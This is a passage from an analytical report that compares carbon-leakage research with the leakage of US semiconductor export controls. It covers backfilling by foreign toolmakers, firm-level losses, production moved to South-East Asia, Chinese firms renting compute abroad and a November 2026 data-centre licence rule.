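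Leakage is also lower when countries act together. Each of the 15 western EU countries has a higher leakage rate acting alone than the bloc does as a whole. If only Belgium raises its energy prices, orders that move to France count as leakage, but French firms gain no advantage over Belgian ones if France raises its prices too.

These rates leave out the fuel-price channel, so they may be too low, especially for large economies whose fuel use affects the world price. They are also estimates for small price changes, and large changes could have different effects.

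Beck and colleagues estimated Danish leakage at about 70% in a December 2020 draft, well above the usual range, but lowered the estimate to 38–56%, depending on the time horizon, in the 2021 version. In both versions, the main cause is the EU's emissions trading system (ETS), which caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry across the EU. When a Danish power station cuts its emissions, it needs fewer permits, so the permit price falls and a plant in another member state buys the spare permits and emits more. Economists call this the waterbed effect. With a fixed cap, it would offset the entire cut, but since a 2018 reform the EU has cancelled some surplus permits, so part of the cut remains.

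Without any EU climate policies, the model's leakage rate for Denmark is 26%, which is typical of a large coalition and close to Misch and Wingender's 24%. The two estimates may be close partly by luck, because the methods cover different channels. Still, the similarity supports the 2020 draft's conclusion that institutions affect leakage much more than the size of the economy does. Small countries acting alone do tend to have higher leakage, but Denmark's extreme figure comes from a shared emissions cap, which lets other members emit what one member cuts.

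### What researchers find after the event

Ex ante estimates come from models and are made before the policy has had its effect, while ex post studies examine what firms and countries did afterwards. Chen and colleagues excluded studies with a medium or high risk of bias, sorted the rest into four groups and calculated an average effect for each group.

| What the studies measured | Evidence | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
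|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 13 estimates from 3 studies | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity generation outside regulated US regions | 60 estimates from 4 studies | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions moved within firms | 4 studies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the investment result is statistically significant. Each number measures how much the policy changed some outcome, and the outcome differs from group to group. For investment, it may be the number of subsidiaries that regulated firms own in places without a carbon price. That count would not distinguish a new steelworks from a new sales office. None of these numbers is a leakage rate, so 1.07 does not mean that 107% of the emissions cut reappeared elsewhere.

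Calculating a leakage rate also requires dividing by the cut in domestic emissions, which most of these studies don't provide. Suppose a policy raises the carbon in a country's imports by 3%, from 50 to 51.5 million tonnes. Leakage through imports is 10% if the policy cut domestic emissions by 15 million tonnes, but 75% if it cut them by only 2 million. A trade effect near zero therefore can't establish that the leakage rate is low.

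Chen and colleagues separate the electricity result by fuel and find that coal-fired generation outside the regulated areas rose by a small but significant amount. The estimated increase in other generation is larger but very uncertain. Much of it comes from gas plants near the north-eastern states that cap emissions from their power stations. Power companies in those states bought electricity from neighbours instead of cleaning up their own plants. Because gas is cleaner than coal, the shift in emissions is smaller than the shift in electricity generation.

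Estimates of leakage within firms vary by country. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) used company reports from 2007 to 2014 that break down each multinational's emissions by region. If the EU's carbon price were pushing production out, emissions should have grown at the same companies' sites elsewhere, but they found no significant evidence of this. In China's regional pilot schemes, by contrast, other researchers found that regulated firms shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies. Around Tokyo, leakage was negative, because firms also cut emissions at their unregulated sites.

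A few ex post studies estimate a leakage rate. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, found that each extra dollar on the carbon price lowers emissions from cement and steel plants by 1.3%. They also found, in what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that trade offsets around 13% of the cut. Beck and colleagues cite a much higher figure from Fowlie and Reguant, a median of 46% for American manufacturing industries without protective measures. Misch and Wingender also used differences in energy prices, but their IMF estimate for the United States is only 7%. Some of the gap is probably because the IMF figure covers more sectors, including power generation, where foreign competition is weak.

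### Why predictions and observations differ

The most obvious explanation for the gap between the models' predictions and the early European data is that the policies were weak. For years the EU gave most permits to industry for free. A steelmaker with free permits pays little or nothing for its emissions, so it has little reason to raise its prices or leave. Naegele and Zaklan, who found no leakage from the EU system before 2013, noted that most sectors had made money from the system on balance. Modellers usually assume a stricter policy, with a substantial carbon price or a 10–30% cut in emissions.

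Misch and Wingender's results support this explanation, because they found substantial leakage when they used a price that did vary. The results also suggest another reason for the low trade estimates. In their data, countries lose exports when energy prices rise but don't import much more, so a study that looks only at imports would miss most of the leakage.

Estimates also depend on the period a study covers. A cement plant lasts for decades, and its owner may keep running it under a carbon price that would rule out building another one there. A study of the first few years of the carbon price would find no change in trade, even if the next plant will be built elsewhere.

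The fuel-price channel is harder for ex post studies to detect, even over long periods. These studies compare regulated firms or countries with unregulated ones. When a climate policy lowers the world price of oil, the change affects both groups, so comparing them does not reveal it. In many CGE models, this channel causes most of the leakage. Even a perfect study of trade flows should therefore find less leakage than a CGE model predicts, and the gap does not by itself show that the models are wrong.

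Weak policies and short study periods can't fully explain the findings, though. China's pilot schemes had an average carbon price of only about $5 a tonne, yet studies conducted three years after they began found that firms were already investing elsewhere. This may be partly because, as Paroussos and colleagues argue, countries that use energy inefficiently respond more strongly to a carbon price. Other policies, such as Chinese support for investment abroad under the Belt and Road Initiative, may also have contributed.

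The models' estimates may also be too low because many models keep capital within each country. This rules out leakage through capital moving abroad, the kind that ex post studies find most clearly. Recent evidence on trade is also less reassuring than older evidence. In *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu studied 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and found that carbon taxes and emissions trading systems increase both the volume and the carbon intensity of imports.

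### Borrowing a carbon number for chips

Estimates of carbon leakage include 14% from Branger and Quirion, 27% from Chen and colleagues and 56% from the Danish study. If an analyst applied these rates to AI chip controls that withheld 1,000 accelerators, China would end up with 860, 730 or 440 fewer, depending on the source. None of the three sources measures anything close to a chip control.

These rates are averages over many industries. In the 2020 Danish draft, leakage was 88% for energy-intensive industry and −10% for trade and services. A chip control covers a few closely related products, so there is no reason to expect its leakage rate to be near an economy-wide average. The carbon rates also come from policies that reduce demand, while a chip control cuts supply, so the estimates for cuts in oil supply are a closer comparison.

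The Armington elasticity would be a problem even in a CGE model built for chips. Economists estimate it from past trade, in which prices changed modestly, whereas a refused licence removes a supplier altogether. The standard version also scales existing trade up or down, so it would miss rivals that start with almost no sales, as the supply formula does.

The finding that leakage falls as a coalition grows is safer to apply to chip export controls, but only for the direction of the effect, not its size. In the model, leakage nearly vanishes when China joins Europe, because China would otherwise have absorbed the lost production. That result does not carry over directly, since China cannot join a coalition whose purpose is to deny it chips. An equivalent reduction in leakage would have to come from adding other countries that could supply China with chips.

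The ex post studies also suggest caution about early data on chips. Chinese companies could legally buy the H20 for part of the period and had stocks of older chips, so they had less need to find replacements. Low leakage in those years would be weak evidence about leakage under a strict control, just as trade under free permits was weak evidence about the effects of a high carbon price. Firms near China's carbon pilots changed their investments within three years, so new factories and data centres may reveal leakage earlier than customs records do.

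## Customers lost to foreign suppliers

A blast-furnace steelworks emits roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, so a carbon price of €50 per tonne adds about €100 to the cost of each tonne of steel. If the steelworks raises its price from €600 to €660, it passes 60% of the new cost on to its customers and loses the other €40 in profit. It can rarely pass on the full cost, because foreign steelworks that don't pay for carbon can keep their old prices.

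The domestic works still loses some orders when it raises its price by 10%. With an Armington elasticity of 3, the ratio of its sales to its foreign competitors' sales falls by about a quarter. If each side sold 100 tonnes before and buyers need as much steel as ever, about 14 tonnes of orders move abroad. The domestic works then emits 28 tonnes less carbon dioxide, but if the foreign works emit 2.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, they emit 35 tonnes more. The lost orders alone therefore raise world emissions, so the policy helps only if the domestic works also makes its remaining steel more cleanly. If it kept its old price, it would lose no orders at first, but it would earn €100 less per tonne and might never replace its furnace.

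If Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, is refused an export licence, it loses the whole order. It cannot absorb part of the refusal or pass part of it on, as a company can with a carbon cost. A foreign steelworks has to be cheaper to win a customer, but a foreign toolmaker can win this one with a slower or more expensive machine because the American machine is no longer on offer. Foreign suppliers can therefore start by replacing American machines with worse ones, so a count of replacement machines may overstate what the buyer has regained.

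Lost sales also mean different things in the two fields. Climate policy would work best if a steelworks cut its emissions and kept all its customers, whereas an export control is meant to stop the sale. When the Netherlands blocks the export of an extreme ultraviolet machine, ASML loses the sale, but there is no leakage because no other company makes one. A seller's losses therefore don't measure leakage, which depends on who serves the customer afterwards.

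### Trade before and after the controls

Bonnet and colleagues collected monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States and six other exporters: the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The data cover 13 customs codes for chips, 17 for equipment and two for wafers. They divide American policy into four waves, dated by when each took effect.

| Wave | Main target | Chip codes affected | Equipment codes affected |
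|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Goods for military use | 1 | 0 |
| August 2022 | Nvidia's AI chips and similar products | 5 | 0 |
| October 2022 | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | 11 | 5 |
| November 2023 | The same goods, with tighter rules | 11 | 5 |

The study leaves out additions to the Entity List, which affect only sales to the companies named. It also wrongly places the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory in the last wave, but this does not affect the estimates because the trade data end before then.

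Exports to China change for many reasons besides American policy. To isolate the effect of the controls, Bonnet and colleagues use a triple difference, which compares months before a control with months after it, China with other destinations, and controlled goods with other chip-related goods. Suppose exports of a controlled machine to China rise by 60%, exports of uncontrolled goods to China rise by 20%, and exports to other countries don't change. The estimated effect is a 33% increase (1.6/1.2 ≈ 1.33). If exports of the controlled machine to other countries also rose by 10%, the estimate would fall to 21%.

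The table gives the main results, with confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Exports to China | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | −21.6% | −39% to 0% |
| American equipment | +19% | −5% to +49% |
| Other exporters' chips | 0% | −12% to +14% |
| Other exporters' equipment | +66.2% | +38% to +100% |

American chip exports fell because shipments shrank, and there is no sign that exporters stopped selling whole product types. But after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, American firms became less likely to export the targeted goods there at all, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper.

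The 66.2% increase in other exporters' equipment sales is worth about $11.45 billion a year, compared with the average before the controls. The increase is only 22.7% under a second method, which gives every trade flow equal weight and ignores months without trade. The gap suggests that most of the growth came from a few large flows.

The EU's equipment exports to China rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%. South Korea and Malaysia had smaller increases that were not statistically significant. Taiwan's equipment exports fell by 37.7% and its chip exports by 25.8%, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American industry. Customs data record where goods ship from, but not which company sells them. Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's chips, so part of Taiwan's decline may be Nvidia's lost sales. American toolmakers also have factories in Singapore, so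 some of Singapore's apparent backfilling may be machines sold by American companies.

The effect on equipment was small at first, strengthened after about eight months and then persisted. The October 2022 wave of controls raised other exporters' equipment sales by 28%, and the November 2023 wave raised them by 74.2%. Their chip exports were about 16% higher at first but about 36% lower ten months after a control. Growing Chinese production may explain the decline.

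In the study, the equivalent export tax is the percentage change in exports divided by a trade elasticity, the percentage by which exports fall when their cost rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 5, the fall in American chip exports corresponds to a tax of 4.3%, or 7.2% by the second method. The steelworks above would face the same percentage cost increases at a carbon price of roughly €13–22. The rise in other countries' equipment exports corresponds to a subsidy of 4.5–13.2%. The upper figure is probably too high even on the study's own assumptions, because simple division is accurate only for small changes. With a constant elasticity of 5, a price cut of about 10% would raise exports by 66%.

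None of this gives a conventional leakage rate for equipment, because there was no measurable fall in American exports to divide by.

China's purchases of American chips fell, and any increase in its purchases from other exporters was too small to detect. Such an increase could still have replaced all the lost American sales. If American chips account for $5 of every $100 that China spends on imported chips, and the other six exporters account for $70, a 21.6% fall in American sales removes $1.08. The other six could replace that by selling about 1.5% more, and the confidence interval is far too wide to rule out an increase of that size.

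### Other reasons for the surge in equipment

The EU's 139% increase is the largest in the study, but it probably has the least to do with lost American customers. ASML presumably accounts for much of it, and no American company makes competing lithography machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes ASML as "effectively unchallenged" by American toolmakers in its main business. Japan's 65% increase is better evidence of backfilling, because the Japanese company Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and with Applied Materials, another American toolmaker.

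Chinese factories also bought from ASML because they expected the Dutch government to follow the American lead. In 2023 it did, restricting ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are a generation behind extreme ultraviolet ones but can still make fairly advanced chips. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese orders for two of the restricted models then dropped to zero, and orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China bought 26% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022 and 70% in 2024. The Dutch control changed which machines China bought and may have made it buy more of them. In June 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* described Chinese chipmakers as still acquiring and repurposing older immersion tools.

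Statements from equipment makers are also consistent with stockpiling. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen cites the heads of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM, who told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" all the equipment they had bought. Many machines were apparently still waiting to be installed.

It is not obvious how to count machines bought early. If a factory buys a machine in 2023 that it would otherwise have bought in 2026, it gains three years of use but no extra machine. If a new control would have blocked the 2026 purchase, the early order avoids the control entirely for that machine. In both cases, annual trade figures from the buying spree overstate foreign suppliers' later sales.

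Chinese industrial policy is harder to rule out. Some of the country's subsidised chip factories would have ordered equipment in 2023 whatever the United States did. The triple difference removes the effect of a general boom in Chinese demand, but not of one that favours the controlled types of machine. When Bonnet and colleagues also allow for changes in Chinese demand within broader product groups, the estimate falls from 66% to about 37%, or from $11.45 billion to roughly $6.4 billion a year. It remains statistically significant, but much of the original figure may reflect a wider boom.

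Reshuffling could inflate the estimate as well. Suppose a supplier sends 100 machines to China and 100 elsewhere, then diverts 20 of the latter to China. China receives 20% more, but the method compares 120 with 80, which gives an increase of 50%. European and American equipment exports to the rest of the world started falling in the second half of 2022, but either diversion or weak demand outside China would produce that pattern. Equipment exports from the non-American suppliers to South-East Asia rose about half as much as those to China. If traders sent some of these machines on to China, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

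### Which companies made the sales

Company records identify the buyers, which customs codes can't. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the three largest American toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam and KLA), which together have 80–85% of the world market. Their Chinese customers spent $38 billion in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of the five companies' revenue.

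The committee also found that the three American firms' sales to Chinese companies that were on an American government restriction list at the time of sale fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The American firms lost about $1.0 billion in annual sales to these companies, while the other two together gained at least $2.8 billion.

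Dividing one by the other would give a badly misleading leakage rate of over 280%. Washington added companies to its lists during the period, and once an existing ASML customer is listed, its ordinary orders count as sales to a restricted company, even if ASML ships exactly what it did before. Most of the increase may also be lithography equipment, which doesn't replace American equipment. The figures do show that listed companies could still buy large amounts of advanced foreign equipment.

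Some of the replacement came from the same American seller supplying different customers, which climate researchers would call internal leakage. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to the wider group that the US government had listed by February 2025 rose by $2.0 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new companies took over the work of the listed ones, but it does not allege that Lam broke the law.

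In early 2025, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold less to restricted companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025. The committee could not tell whether the companies had changed their sales practices or only delayed deliveries. Sales may also have fallen because customers had already bought more than they needed.

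Chinese toolmakers are gaining customers too. The committee puts their share of the Chinese market at 6% in 2020 and 14% in 2023. Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) cites a Huatai Securities estimate of 21% for the second quarter of 2025, up six percentage points from a year earlier. The sources may define the market differently, but both show the share rising. Chinese toolmakers remain weak in lithography, ion implantation and measurement tools.

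### The dispute over American market share

Two reports from CSIS, a Washington think tank, differ on how this has affected American toolmakers. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that broad, unilateral American controls drive Chinese factories to "design out" American tools and replace them with Chinese or third-country ones. They say the American companies then lose revenue, spend less on research and eventually lose their technological lead. The toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation funded their report.

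Reinsch and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest for deposition, etching, process control and testing tools, because strong American companies in these fields have capable foreign rivals. They also expect lost sales of tools that need no licence, because the rules are complicated and change often. A Chinese factory may therefore prefer a Japanese machine even when it could legally buy an American one. They accept controls on machines with a single supplier, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

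Allen, whose report had funding from the RAND Corporation, replies with sales figures. The three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). Replacing foreign tools was also Chinese policy long before the controls. A 2015 roadmap set a target of making 30% of the equipment for fairly advanced chips in China by 2025.

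The case of the memory-chip maker YMTC complicates both arguments. In 2019, when no significant American control applied to it, YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. The timing supports Allen's view that relaxing controls now would not win such customers back. But YMTC acted because it feared future controls after the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, so American policy contributed to the decision.

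Allen's revenue figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company's revenue can grow while its market share falls. For example, a company that sells $40 million of tools in a $100 million market and later $50 million in a $150 million market has grown by 25%, but its share has dropped from 40% to 33%. Bonnet and colleagues found that the United States lost share in China's equipment imports while the EU gained, although production in American companies' Asian factories accounts for part of that loss. Allen also thinks stockpiling is the most likely reason for the strong sales. If so, the sales are a poor guide to how American companies will do once it stops.

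The other half of Allen's argument is that the world needs a certain number of chips, so if China cannot make them, factories elsewhere will buy the tools instead. ASML's finance chief told analysts in 2024 that the company forecasts sales from global demand for wafers and does not model China separately. On this view, toolmakers make up their lost Chinese sales elsewhere. This is plausible for advanced equipment, where China has few alternatives. It is much less plausible for etching tools, since a Chinese factory that buys them from Japan still makes the chips, and no factory opens elsewhere to replace it.

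The two reports disagree less about policy than about the evidence, because both want allied governments to join the controls. If the allies refuse, Reinsch and colleagues would limit further American controls, while Allen warns that "half measures" carry nearly all the costs of strict controls and few of the benefits. The backfilling data support Reinsch and colleagues' position for tools that suppliers in Japan or the EU can replace quickly. For tools that only American companies make well, a control can work without allies, but denying China the machine also harms the seller.

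### Profits, share prices and jobs

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured that damage across all sectors, not only chips. It tracked American suppliers after the US government put one of their Chinese customers on an export control list, such as the Entity List, and compared each supplier with American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

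The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% on average within 20 trading days, after allowing for movements in the wider market. That is a loss of $857 million for the average company and about $130 billion for all 156 companies in the sample. Over the next three years, revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Investment did not change significantly, but banks lent less to the affected companies and charged them higher interest.

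Those are large effects for companies whose customers were, on average, only 9.4% Chinese. One reason is that suppliers went beyond what the law required and also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, perhaps because those customers might resell to listed ones. The study's coefficients imply that suppliers formed about 40% fewer new relationships in China. They did not find enough new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for this, so their total number of customers fell by about 13%.

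Competing suppliers in allied countries that already sold to the listed Chinese companies increased their revenue by about 14–17%, though their profits did not rise measurably. The listed companies also found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. This is probably the clearest firm-level evidence of backfilling, but it does not give a leakage rate, because the study does not report how many dollars of lost American sales the foreign suppliers replaced.

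The failure to find new customers seems to contradict Allen's claim that demand moves elsewhere, but both may be true of different companies. Nvidia can sell a scarce accelerator to another waiting buyer, while a firm that makes a component for one Chinese company's phones has no other buyers waiting. New factories also take longer to build than the three years the study covers.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to study co-author Marco Macchiavelli, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. By that standard, a control that hurts an American company is acceptable if no other supplier takes its customers. The revenue gains of allied suppliers suggest that the controls in the study often did not meet this standard.

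A supplier whose customer is added to the Entity List may lose that customer entirely and gets no compensation. Companies under the EU's emissions trading system had a much easier time in its early years, when industry got most of its permits for free and most sectors made money from the system.

Crosignani and colleagues suggest pairing export controls with policies that increase domestic demand for the same products, and point to the subsidies for American chip factories in the CHIPS Act of 2022. Such subsidies would protect the seller, much as free permits protect a steelworks, but they would do less to reduce leakage. Free permits can help the steelworks keep its customers, whereas an American toolmaker that gains orders at home still can't ship to the Chinese factory. Its Japanese rival often can, unless orders from the new American factories also fill the rival's capacity.

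## Production and computing that move abroad

A steelmaker that faces a carbon price can shift production to its own plant in a country without one and keep supplying the same buyers. Emissions move abroad, just as they would if it lost those buyers to foreign rivals. But a company that relocates production can keep its market share, so its sales figures won't show the leakage. Researchers have to look at where companies build and where they emit.

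Graichen and colleagues (2008, cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues) distinguish operational leakage from investment leakage. In operational leakage, a company runs its European plant less and a foreign plant more, which can start within months if the foreign plant has spare capacity. In investment leakage, the company stops expanding or renewing its European plant and builds elsewhere. This usually takes years.

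### Which carbon industries can move

Suppose a carbon price adds €100 to the cost of a tonne of European steel. Making the steel abroad avoids that charge but adds €40 for shipping, and a new plant costs €150 per tonne of output over its lifetime. If the European plant has many years left, moving costs €190 a tonne and saves €100, so the company stays. Once the plant wears out, the company must pay the €150 wherever it builds, so moving adds only the €40 for shipping and still saves €100. The company then builds its next plant abroad.

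Cement production is harder to move abroad because cement sells for so little per tonne that trucking it inland uses up much of the saving. An electronics assembler can move far more easily because its products are light and its equipment is cheap to replace, but it emits so little carbon that it has hardly any reason to.

Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, found much the same pattern among German multinationals. They matched firms regulated by the EU system with similar firms it leaves out, and compared how investment outside the EU changed in each group. The investment records came from a confidential database at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, according to the news service Clean Energy Wire.

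Koch and Basse Mama estimate that regulation reduced investment outside the EU by an average of 0.2%, which is almost nothing, but they describe the standard error of 0.16 as large. If the standard error is in log units, as that description suggests, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than a third.

A small number of regulated firms with relatively little fixed capital increased their investment outside the EU by 52% (plus or minus 47 percentage points). These firms emitted little and did not belong to the energy-intensive sectors that the EU tries to protect. Regulated firms as a whole also had 28% more affiliates outside the EU than they would have had otherwise (plus or minus 24 points), perhaps in preparation for later moves. The pooled effect on investment in Chen and colleagues' review can therefore be large even if few emissions have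 moved.

D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2022), in *Environmental Policy and Investment Location*, studied only investment in new factories and other new productive capacity, from 2005 to 2012. They modelled each company's choice of country as a trade-off between a lower carbon cost abroad and higher costs to build and operate there. The carbon price discouraged investment in Europe, especially by companies that pollute heavily, but the amount diverted was small. The effect disappeared when they assumed that all companies in an industry pollute equally, so studies that rely on industry averages could miss it. They also calculate that the same investment can produce up to 15 times more emissions in a country with no carbon price and cheap coal and oil. A small loss of investment could therefore move a larger share of emissions.

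Multinationals that already own foreign plants should find it easiest to shift production. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied 1,122 of them, including 261 that the EU system regulates, and could rule out a leakage rate above 14% within these companies. The regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe. Clean technology may have spread from their European plants to their other plants, or higher European costs may have made all their products more expensive, so that they sold less everywhere. The drop in sales outweighs leakage if customers respond to higher prices by cutting purchases more readily than the company can replace European production with foreign production.

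The Bundesbank's *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024) likewise found no significant evidence that German companies had relocated in response to stricter emissions rules. However, since 2014, companies operating mainly in the European Economic Area have cut emissions more than companies in the same sector with large investments outside it. This could be operational leakage, which needs no new investment, or less of the multinationals' production may simply face a European carbon price.

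D'Arcangelo and Galeotti's data end in 2012 and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' data end in 2014, so neither study covers the much higher carbon prices of recent years.

### American toolmakers in South-East Asia

American toolmakers were moving production abroad long before the United States restricted sales of advanced equipment to all of China. Barbe and Hunt (2022), in a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used company filings to calculate the share of each firm's floor space that was overseas. Between 2005 and 2020, that share rose from 13% to 40% at Applied Materials and from 0% to 67% at KLA. Lam doesn't publish comparable figures, but in 2020 it announced a plant in Malaysia that became its largest.

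Floor space is a rough measure of production, partly because the companies didn't always separate factories from other buildings. Singapore and similar locations had about the same share of world equipment exports in 2020 as in 2015, even though their exports had grown.

The companies gave ordinary business reasons for these moves. They had bought foreign firms and kept those firms' factories, or they wanted to be near chipmakers in East Asia because the machines are often huge and expensive to ship. KLA's founder chose Israel for its engineers, although other countries offered better tax deals. Barbe and Hunt found no company that publicly blamed trade tensions. They warn that companies' explanations are self-serving, but most of the growth in floor space happened before there were significant export controls to avoid.

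By 2025, China was importing far more equipment from South-East Asia than directly from the United States. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* gives these figures from Chinese customs data:

| Shipped to China from | Value in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $5.7 billion | up more than 17% |
| Malaysia | $3.4 billion | more than doubled |
| United States | about $2 billion | down more than 34% |

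Applied Materials, Lam and KLA nevertheless earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. Even if they had made every machine that the three countries shipped, those machines would account for only $11.1 billion of this. The rest probably came from factories in other countries and from spare parts and servicing, though the companies' financial years also don't match the calendar year.

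American shipments fell by about $1 billion, while shipments from Singapore and Malaysia together rose by at least $2.5 billion. Moving production out of the United States can't by itself explain an increase that large. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that American toolmakers were expanding in the region to serve customers outside the United States, and that demand for Lam's equipment had outgrown its American factories. Tariffs may also have contributed, because a machine built in Malaysia avoids Chinese duties on American goods.

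### When a move escapes the control

A steelworks that moves from Germany to Egypt leaves the EU's emissions trading system, but a chip equipment maker that moves from California to Malaysia may still be subject to American export controls. This is because the foreign direct product rule can cover machines made abroad with American technology.

Moving production of a machine from California to Malaysia causes leakage when the machine needs a licence if shipped from California but not if shipped from Malaysia, and the company sells it to a Chinese customer that could not otherwise have bought it. If the machine needs a licence from both places or from neither, the move changes only its country of origin.

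Most of the $19 billion was presumably for goods that the companies could also have sold from the United States. If so, the trade through Singapore and Malaysia gave China little that the controls were meant to withhold.

Some moves abroad could realistically escape a control, though. Before October 2022, all three companies told investors that they could, if necessary, supply Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List from their overseas factories. Barbe and Hunt warned that ordinary unilateral controls usually don't prevent this. They thought extraterritorial rules could prevent it, at least in the short run, but would give manufacturers a reason to remove American technology from their products.

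### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Computing is much easier to move than steelmaking. Engineers in Beijing can send data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia and get a trained model back at little cost, and the data centre's owner pays for the building and the chips. A Chinese company that can't import advanced accelerators can therefore keep its staff at home and rent the chips elsewhere. Tang and Tran describe such remote access as "a path of least resistance" around controls on physical chips.

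The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia (as cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused the Chinese AI lab Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Quartz (2026) also described uncertainty about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences.

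Not all of this renting is leakage. A Chinese company with customers in Indonesia would have good reason to rent computers nearby even without export controls, just as KLA had good reason to build in Singapore.

Rented computing is also easier to take away than a smuggled chip. Cloud companies already meter each customer's use and can cut off access immediately, as Tang and Tran point out, whereas a chip that reaches Shenzhen can run there for years.

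### The licence rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route by controlling the chips that go into data centres. Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of licence applications and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

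"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that leading labs use for their largest training runs.

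A Chinese lab might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H200s from each of ten data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The ten sites might therefore exceed the threshold if the lab connected them to train a single model, but stay below it if the lab used them for separate jobs. Tang and Tran report that if a company could split the work across ten clusters, several experts in their working group would set the threshold at about a tenth of the computing they wanted to control. That would catch more evasion, but cloud companies would have to monitor many more ordinary customers.

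The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The climate equivalent would be an EU charge on a German company's emissions anywhere in the world, which would leave the company little to gain by moving its factories. A Chinese company could still try to move its headquarters or hide who owns it, and BIS requires data centres to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership.

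Data centres that already have their chips are harder to control. If one later starts selling significant computing power to Chinese companies, the rule treats this as a change of use that needs a licence. Those that started before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That gives data centres a strong reason to comply if they want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less reason if they don't plan to expand. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier deployments open to dispute.

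The new restrictions appear to leave out data centres in the United States, because BIS describes them as covering exports to overseas data centres, and a chip that stays in the country is not exported. Tang and Tran write that foreign use of American-based chips raises separate legal questions. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by February 2026, would extend export-control law to cloud services.

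### Early effects on prices and Chinese labs

Suppliers had begun to restrict rentals before the rule took effect. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that some sellers of Nvidia chips went further later that month, telling specialised cloud companies they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms. This condition is stricter than the rule, which allows rentals below the threshold. After earlier additions to the Entity List, American suppliers similarly dropped Chinese customers who were not on it.

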